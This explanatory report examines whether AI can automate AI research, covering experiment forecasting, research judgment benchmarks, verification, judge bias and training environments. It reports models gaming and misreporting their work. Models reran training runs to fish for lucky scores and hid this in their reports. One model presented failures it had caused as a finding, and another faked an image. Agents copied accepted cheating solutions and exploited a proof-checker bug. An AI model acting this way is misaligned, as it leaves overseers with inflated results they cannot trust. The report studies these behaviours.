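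### Predicting which experiment will pay

Models are already fairly good at some kinds of forecasting. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models which of three training recipes would work best on an artificial dataset. The team had trained every recipe from ten random starting points and kept only questions with a clear winner. The best models were right about 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten human researchers, who each answered 50 of the 500 questions, averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%.

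The models did best at comparing optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. The top models scored 85% to 87% on those comparisons. When the recipes differed only in architecture, the top models scored 58% to 61% and GPT-6 Astra scored 38%. The best human score on these questions was 65%, though it is probably based on only about 17 questions.

Models also gave too little weight to the data. Some pairs of questions compared the same recipes on two different datasets, and the better recipe changed with the dataset. Accuracy on those pairs fell to between 46% and 50%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer both times. These weaknesses matter because architecture and data accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

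Forecasting which experiments will work can already save compute. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step of a machine learning task. A language model compared the programs in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Across 20 tasks, each given 24 hours on one chip, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. It reached 0.729 when the language model could run small pilot experiments before choosing.

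Both versions matched the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours, so choosing well had about the same effect as using 1.6 times the compute. The team also ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the best, without counting the extra runs toward the agent's compute, and this scored 0.748. The chooser with pilot experiments therefore got about 70% of the benefit of running all the candidates. Even near-perfect selection left the agent well short of 1, partly because a chooser can't pick an idea that nobody has proposed.

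Kanke tested AI agents on experiments the agents had designed. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. The models predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments in groups of five. Other AI agents then tried to run all the experiments, including those ranked last.

AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The proposing agent's first choice was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well, because agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and rank them highly. The agents' predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals.

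The agents therefore seem better at producing reasonable experiments than at identifying which matter most. But Kanke did not compare the agents with humans, and models did all the judging. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

### Working toward a known target

*TasteVal* covers a longer stretch of research, in which a model designs an experiment, reads the result and designs the next one. A separate coding agent does all the programming, to isolate the model's judgment. The eight tasks include selecting training text and fine-tuning models, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

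Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach a comparable result. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt. The leading models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have since doubled every three months. If that pace lasted a year, the improvement in judgment would help as much on these tasks as a chip 16 times as fast.

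Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the benchmark, put the new trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model's probability that better research judgment would be enough to produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that judgment improves as quickly in frontier research as on their small tasks.

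Models are reaching a given result much sooner, but the quality of their final results with the full budget has improved much more slowly. It doubles about every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. An intelligence explosion would need both kinds of progress, since a lab that reaches known results faster eventually needs better ones.

The models' scores also depend on having a clear target. When the experimenters hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's score fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drops might be due to chance. The experts never attempted this harder version.

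Claude Fable 5.1 was also weak at reading results. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. They had a model classify 540 submissions, and it found none with a structural component that was missing from the existing literature. The human submissions contained none either, so the result isn't strong evidence that AI can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for people or AI to develop a new kind of method.

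### Open-ended projects

The clearest failures come from projects with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles what a model was built to handle. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

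The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They rented and repaired computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Twelve of the study's coauthors had made predictions beforehand, and nearly all who answered the question on engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The same group gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

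Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to those the human authors had first considered, but rejected the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed. The human reviewer called that inference "a huge leap".

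Both agents misjudged when to quit. They gave up promising ideas too early, then held on to weak ones for days. After about the first ten hours, neither changed its basic approach, even though their own AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts. Instead, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

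Reviewers judged only two papers, and they knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have since come out. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research like this. If most of that development consists of improving well-defined scores, *TasteVal* is the better guide.

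In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments.

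In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A lab that believed this would have wasted the pilot and might have paid for a larger study of failures that the limit had caused.

Epoch tested six newer models in a second round in November, and none met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are about equal on the ECI. A general capability score can therefore be a poor guide to which model would be better at research.

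AI was still some help, even though it fell short on every task. Epoch removed one charting task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in a single try, and now partly automates that step. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score also rose by 17 points in about a month. But an automated loop would have no employee to correct the remaining mistakes.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish in four areas of computer science. The AI agents fell well short of the human community, mainly in turning a general direction into a concrete approach. This method would penalize a good idea that the community had missed, so it measures agreement with human researchers better than it measures research judgment.

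Results from inside the AI companies fit this pattern. *METR*, an online profile of the organization, summarizes its test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would take several days to a week to find, build and test those insights. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

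In October, Anthropic's staff told METR they saw "signs of life", but AI was still not making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR also found that the pace of progress had doubled. This does not show that AI's judgment has caught up because, as Lorica points out, much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The underlying data measure how much of the work AI has taken over. Claude could lead most of that work while people still decided which problems were worth the compute.

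### Can AI learn judgment from feedback?

Many researchers expected judgment to follow from coding skill. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which models first become very good at programming and then gradually learn to do research. One thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be almost good enough at machine learning research. Since then, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested have managed the engineering but failed at the research, so learning to do research is at least taking longer than learning to program.

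The optimistic case is that AI can learn judgment as people do, by making predictions and finding out whether they were right, and can do this much more often. Kanke's experiments each had at most 45 minutes on one chip. A lab with 1,000 such chips could produce 32,000 results a day, and a model could learn something from each about which ideas work. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that labs may not yet be training models directly for this skill. If so, the skill's recent growth is a by-product of other improvements.

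In a small demonstration, Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 answer new questions, propose general rules and update its confidence in each rule as the results came in. Giving 20 of these rules to GPT-4o, a much older model, brought it almost to the level Opus 5 reached without them. This shows that lessons from experiments can transfer to another model, but not that they would help with larger models or unfamiliar problems, because the test questions came from the same generator as the practice ones.

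Research judgment may be hard to train because the most important feedback is slow and rare. Large training runs take months, so a lab can learn from only a few in a row each year. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and by then many other decisions have affected the outcome. Foster and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can write a proposal quickly, but testing it may take anywhere from hours to decades of chip time.

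Other sources of feedback are easier to get but less reliable. A model could learn from the decisions researchers made in past projects, though this would mostly teach it to imitate them. It could also learn from AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer able to recognize good research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried the most serious ones among minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether those reviewers would have recognized a good one.

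AI can probably learn some of these skills more easily than others. Predicting the result of a short experiment gives quick, clear feedback, and models have been improving at it. In *TasteVal*'s prediction test, they have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Checking for lucky results and stopping failed runs should also be trainable, because a lab can rerun experiments to see whether a judgment was right. Choosing a problem is the hardest to learn, and none of these tests provides much evidence that models are learning to do it well.

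### Could volume replace judgment?

If experiments are cheap enough, a lab doesn't have to choose well. In Kanke's study, it cost about $15 to have one agent propose five experiments and then run them all, and on average two of the five were sound, valuable and new. At that price, a lab would have little reason to worry about ranking the experiments, and it could also afford the 2% chooser's 500 slots.

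The same strategy fails when each experiment needs a large share of the lab's chips. Running more experiments also helps less if agents keep proposing the same ideas. For one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models worked both alone and in teams, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment. Reviewers judged that only 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. If 500 experiments test the same 100 ideas five times each, the chooser with a 2% success rate still gets only about two different successes.

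More thinking is another possible substitute, but the evidence for it is weak. *TasteVal* includes a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. Its judgment score rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%, though the margin of error includes no improvement. In *ArchitectureIQ*, longer reasoning rarely changed a model's answer.

Combining volume with filtering seems more likely to work than volume alone. A lab could generate thousands of ideas, filter them with a forecaster, test the remaining ones at small scale and run only the best at large scale. Foster and colleagues' agents already do part of this. The lab would still need good judgment to decide which small-scale results to trust.

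### Tests that would separate the explanations

Kanke proposes giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own experiments. The agents' choices would then have consequences, unlike in the study where everything ran. Repeating the test with 5 and 25 times the budget for the agents would show whether running more experiments can make up for weaker judgment. If agents match the human experts with five times the budget, it can, at least where experiments take little compute. If the extra experiments mostly repeat earlier ones, more chips will not make up for weaker judgment.

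Researchers could test whether feedback can teach judgment by training a model on the results of many small experiments, then having it predict the results of much larger ones in areas it has not seen. Accurate predictions would be strong evidence that quick feedback from small experiments can substitute for slow feedback from large ones. If the model got better only at predicting small experiments, the number of large runs would limit how fast judgment could improve.

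Testing whether models can choose good research problems takes longer. Models and experienced researchers could each recommend research directions, and a lab could fund some from both lists without telling the teams who had suggested them. Judging the results might take a year or more. Kirgis and colleagues plan a faster check, repeating their study with more papers and stronger models. If the newer agents still abandon good ideas after weak tests, they will have improved at coding and on benchmarks without learning good judgment.

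## Checking its own work

GPT-6 Astra's false finding about output length did no damage because Epoch's staff caught it. People still do much of this checking at AI companies. At Anthropic, they review the code Claude writes, which already slows the company down. A lab that wants research to run without people has to automate the checking too, and for that it needs a reliable verifier, meaning a test, program or model that can separate good work from bad without human help.

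### How small errors add up

Suppose a research project takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed 37% of the time (0.99^100). If a checker catches nine in ten errors early enough to fix them, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong, and the project succeeds 90% of the time.

The difference grows with the length of the project. Over 1,000 steps, the AI would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts on its own, but 37% of the time with the checker.

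| Checker | Chance that 100 steps all end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Catches half of all errors | 61% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 90% |
| Catches 90%, but spoils 1% of the correct steps | 33% |
| Two checkers that each catch 90%, with unrelated blind spots | 99% |
| Two copies of one checker, with the same blind spots | 90% |

A checker that sometimes "corrects" good work can be worse than no checker, because there is much more good work to spoil than bad work to fix. Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses, which is doubtful when both are copies of the same model.

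Checking is also harder when good ideas are rare. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and a checker accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. It would accept nine good ideas and about 50 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted ideas would be good. To raise that share to 90%, the checker would have to accept no more than one in every 1,000 bad ideas.

The same checker would be very useful to a human team, which could look through 59 ideas instead of 1,000 and lose only one good one. But it would be a poor replacement for the team, which is why AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do research alone.

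### From one generation to the next

In a self-improvement loop, an error can persist after the project that produced it ends. Later experiments may rely on a false finding. If the checker approves a wrong answer and the lab trains on it, the next model learns the mistake, and that model may then become the checker for its own successor. A bug in the scoring code distorts every later comparison.

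Much depends on whether AI models get better at checking their work as they improve in other ways. Suppose unnoticed errors make each new model a slightly worse checker, so that it accepts 7% of bad ideas instead of 5%, and then 10%. The share of accepted ideas that are good falls from 15% to 11% and then 8%. If each new model instead halves the share of bad ideas it accepts, the share of accepted ideas that are good rises from 15% to 27% and then 42%.

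Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this the "Evaluation Problem" in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They think it could be one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, which might stall or degenerate if feedback cannot scale as fast as the AI does. They cite evidence that models repeatedly trained on their own raw output stop improving and can get worse.

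A model can spend extra computing power searching for a better answer than its first one, and the lab can train the next version on the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, but it could always use the rules of the game to determine who had won.

Training a model also exposes some errors, because the lab will notice if a change makes the next model obviously worse. Errors are most likely to persist if they leave the usual test scores unchanged or raise them.

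### Is checking easier than doing?

A model can improve on its own only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is wide for a Sudoku puzzle, because anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. There is almost no gap for the date of an obscure battle, since a model that can't recall the date probably won't recognize it either.

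Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, then marks its own answers. It approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it approves, 64% are right, so a lab could train the next version on them and expect some improvement. If the model approved right and wrong answers equally often, only 40% of the approved answers would be right, the same share as before marking.

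*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. Outside feedback helped, for example when a model could run its code and see the errors. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models struggled to find mistakes but could often repair one when told where it was. These studies came before reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to what models can do now.

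Later work suggests the problem eases in larger models. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared models that learned from their own feedback with models that learned from a perfect checker. The smallest model, with about a billion parameters, often turned correct solutions into wrong ones, like the checker in the table that spoils good steps. Models with 12 billion or more parameters came closer to the results with the perfect checker. Leading models are presumably much larger.

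But the same study found a limit that might apply to models of any size. A model with four billion parameters improved using its own feedback on logic puzzles about who is lying, when the puzzles had two or three people. That feedback was not good enough for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight. Self-checking failed on the problems furthest beyond the model's ability, which are the kind a self-improving system would eventually have to solve.

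Progress also tends to slow as the gap closes between how well a model solves problems and how well it checks answers. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats this gap as a store of energy that drives improvement, and tests the theory on small models, mainly in mathematics. A hypothetical model that solves 60% of problems, with a checker good enough to support 80%, would reach 70%, then 75%, then 77.5% if each round of training closed half the gap. It would not pass 80% unless the checker improved. In one of the paper's experiments, the model's accuracy rose while its uncertainty fell, so its answers varied less as it approached the limit.

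*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the gap is not universal and depends on how hard the problem is and on the abilities of both the model that answers and the model that checks. The survey also cites a finding that models checking their own code filter out errors but can be too rigid, which reduces the variety of good solutions. This could hinder research, because new ideas are more likely than familiar ones to look wrong.

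### When a model is wrong, does it show?

A lab would have less checking to do if models flagged the steps they were unsure of. Some do this much more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put that rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

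If a long project contains ten facts that the model doesn't know, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would leave about six false statements in the work, and Gemini 4 Argon's would usually leave none. This wide range suggests that frequent guessing results from how companies train and configure their models, and that they could reduce it. But it is easier to know when to withhold a fact than to know that an experiment has a flaw nobody has thought of.

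Another easy check is to ask the model the same question several times. This catches random slips but not errors the model makes every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam and added irrelevant information to some of them. The added information cut average accuracy from 55% to 44%, but answers were just as stable over five repeats, at 87% on the paper's consistency scale compared with 86%. A lab that trusted consistent answers would have accepted many wrong ones.

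A coherent explanation was not a reliable sign of correct reasoning either. When the models explained their answers to the original problems, 86% of the explanations were coherent, but only 58% had correct reasoning. The study included many weak models, and the strongest model solved 83% of the original problems.

Even the leading models are not fully consistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant.

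That result probably overstates the problem for AI research. The team built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture. An AI researcher can usually read the results of its experiments as numbers. But the test contained nothing resembling 100 steps of research.

### Models judging models

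Having a separate model check the work helps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that AI agents are too optimistic about their own work and rarely criticize it, but produce better results when a second agent reviews each draft as a demanding client would.

The Center also tried to replace its human judges, who decide whether AI agents have completed real freelance projects to a professional standard. It tuned an AI judge to match the human verdicts on older models, then used it on newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

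For example, one project asked GPT-5.5 for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and faked a picture with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in professional software, and current AI agents are weak at operating such software, whether they are doing the work or checking it.

The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, which matters because a lab often needs to know only whether one version is better than another. But if the lab used that judge to choose hundreds of changes in a row, it would also be selecting for work that fools the judge, and the ranking might not stay correct for long.

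Models also tend to favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote the answers made almost no difference. Each judge favored answers from other models in its family about as much as its own, so a company that uses one of its models to check another may not avoid the bias. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

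Part of this has a less troubling explanation. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often judge that wrong answer to be correct, whether or not it recognizes the answer as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing judges with models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly all the apparent bias. On a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

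In a loop without people, wrong answers get through whether the checker is too weak to catch them or has a real preference for familiar work. Errors from weak ability should become rarer as models improve, but errors from preference might not. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce the bias and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Labs could reduce their exposure to the bias by using checkers from several companies, at least while those companies train their models differently.

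### Cheating on the test

A fixed test avoids biased judges, but the AI may find a way to pass it without doing the work. Epoch AI saw this in an experiment close to real AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

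Both models struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in any one run, it has a 64% chance of looking good at least once in 20 runs. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores, and Claude Fable 5 described some as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out.

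After people removed the inflated results, Claude Fable 5's gain was zero and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 15% of the human method's, apparently from copying older techniques. Owen and Bye could not tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. An automated loop that accepted the reports would have built two nearly worthless methods into its next model.

Cheating can also spread between agents. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) covers a study by Sumer Vaid of 20,111 agents running on six leading models. After seeing that a test had accepted a cheating solution, 94% of coding agents copied one. They kept cheating on new problems and even after a rejection. This suggests that one hole in a test could affect a whole team of AI researchers within hours if they can all see one another's work.

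Sometimes a test's official answers are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a well-known set of very hard questions written by experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered those 16 questions correctly would be marked wrong. People can find such errors while they still understand the subject better than the models do, but this gets harder as the models overtake them.

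### What happens when checking is cheap

Mathematics shows how far AI can go with a reliable verifier. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language with a small, trusted program that checks that every step follows from the ones before. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was produced, so it works equally well for a careful person and an erratic AI.

Suppose a proof needs 10,000 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. Without a checker, it has no realistic chance of producing a correct proof. If the proof checker Lean rejects each wrong step immediately, the model needs to try about 20,000 steps. Real proofs also need a plan, since a valid step may not help finish the proof, but with the checker a failed attempt only wastes time.

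In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean version of a proof of its generalized form. Genewein and colleagues list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in one batch, many of them in Lean. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. The main result has a Lean proof, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

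Some results are much easier to check than to find, and barely need a proof checker. An extreme example is a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model, which showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

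These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know how to prove. They also resolve part of the worry about checking work beyond human ability, because Lean can confirm a proof that no person has managed to follow, and it doesn't have to become more capable as the mathematicians do.

Lean still can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended, and the software around it can have bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents then objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. The researchers thought these objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a person. AI might therefore help protect a verifier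 as well as attack it.

### How much of AI research resembles a proof?

Some parts of AI research are almost as easy to check as mathematics, while others have no clear answer. The times in this table are rough.

| Question | How a lab finds out | Time | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the faster code give the same output? | Compare it with the old code | Seconds to minutes | Cases that nobody tested |
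| Does a change lower a small model's training loss? | Train with and without it, several times | Minutes to hours | Lucky runs |
| Does the change still help at full size? | Train a large model | Three months or more | Too few runs to rule out luck |
| Can the model run a long research project? | Give it projects and have experts judge them | Days to months | Judges who miss errors or disagree |
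| Is this model better in the world? | Watch what people achieve with it | Months to years | No agreed measure, and many other causes |

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so reaching a target loss is the closest thing in AI research to proving a theorem. But a proof is either right or wrong, while an apparent improvement in loss may be due to chance. If scores typically vary by 1% from one run to the next, a lab needs about 32 runs with a change and 32 without it to detect a true improvement of 0.5%. Labs can easily do that many runs with small models, but they can't with the largest ones.

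Code is harder to verify than a proof. Automatic tests can show that a program works, but the people who maintain a software project also care whether a change is readable, necessary and safe to build on. Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, tries to measure this with *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, so a lot of work still depends on people who can recognize the changes a maintainer would reject.

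Genewein and colleagues see two ways to get feedback on an AI's general intelligence. AI could create new tests automatically, for example by having one model set problems for another to solve. But it is difficult to build a practical set of such tests that measures general intelligence and not a collection of separate skills. The other way is to judge AI by its progress on an open-ended goal such as science. Such progress is harder to mistake for a narrow skill, but the feedback is rare and noisy, so each round of improvement would take longer.

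Nobody seems to have measured how AI research is divided among the rows of this table. A good starting point would be Anthropic's list of 378 categories of research work. Staff could estimate how long a trustworthy check takes in each category and how often current checks miss planted errors. If most of the work had quick and reliable checks, poor verification would be a weak reason to expect a slowdown.

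For now, the best argument for a fast loop is that it could run mainly on tasks that are easy to check. AI could keep improving algorithmic efficiency with little help from people, and labs could use the savings to train stronger models. But in Tadepalli's model, acceleration also requires AI to take over the research tasks it can't yet do. Many of those tasks, such as deciding what to study and when to believe a surprising result, are hard to check. A lab that can test efficiency well but not judgment might make its AI researchers much cheaper to run long before it could trust them to work alone.

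## What current training methods can and cannot teach

A lab whose models have poor research judgment can try to train the next one to have better judgment, but the most productive current training method works only on tasks where the lab can score the model's attempts.

The model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of mostly human writing, and the training process adjusts it after each error. To predict well, it has to pick up facts, grammar, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Companies then fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to make it better at carrying out tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, these later stages have begun to use more computing power than the first. When training ends, the company freezes the model, so it no longer changes with experience.

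### How a training environment works

A model trained by reinforcement learning needs an environment to practice in. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers, an environment is usually a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a set of actions the model can take. A task consists of an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result.

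Training a model to fix a bug in a program goes roughly like this:

1. A builder copies a software project at a moment when some of its tests fail.
2. The model tries to fix the bug, perhaps 64 separate times.
3. The grader runs the tests and scores each attempt.
4. The training process makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

The model learns from the differences between its attempts. If all 64 fail, training has no success to reinforce. A model that fixes the bug 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is only 6%. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a lab might drop the task for harder ones.

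This kind of training therefore strengthens skills a model already shows occasionally. Labs can go beyond those skills by ordering tasks by difficulty, because practice on tasks the model solves 5% of the time may help it solve harder ones.

### Prices, and AI as the builder

Human experts do much of the work of making environments. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a specialist designs the documents, spreadsheets and success criteria. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

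The prices below come from Barber and Denain, except those for recorded work, which Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports from China. The price of website copies originally comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Mechanize, which sells training tasks, estimated the computing cost.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Record of a user's actions | $150 to $440 |
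| Record of a work task with every step | About $1,500 |
| One training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The computing used to train a model on a task often costs more than the task itself, so a badly made task can waste more money than it saves. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes this argument, which suits the company's business, but the arithmetic is reasonable. It estimated that a typical attempt at a task uses 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt costs $1.50, and Mechanize expected attempts to become about five times as long within a year.

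Quality is also hard to maintain. Huxiu reports that Chinese labs have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data in disorder. Even SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, had serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI checked.

AI is making environments much cheaper to produce. *Agent-World* (2026) describes systems in which language models write the simulated software, databases and scoring rules. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four methods for having a model create tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each method produced 100 environments that passed its checks, using 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens. At Mechanize's price per token, each environment cost less than 50 cents. These environments are simpler than a copy of Slack, and a task can pass the checks without being worth learning. *SPADE* (2026) also trains the AI that builds the environments,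 through self-play.

Better models build better practice material for their successors, which is already a self-improvement loop. It can run without any new learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues compare it to human culture, in which each generation starts from the books and tools the last one left.

### Why easily scored work comes first

A thousand tasks with 64 attempts each produce 64,000 results to grade. If a lawyer at $400 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, one round of grading would cost $6.4 million. A program that grades by comparing numbers in a spreadsheet would cost almost nothing to run. The lawyer could instead write scoring instructions once for an AI judge to apply, but the judge's errors would affect the training.

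Labs therefore started by training models on mathematics and code. Barber and Denain found growing demand for training tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. This work is valuable and fairly easy to score.

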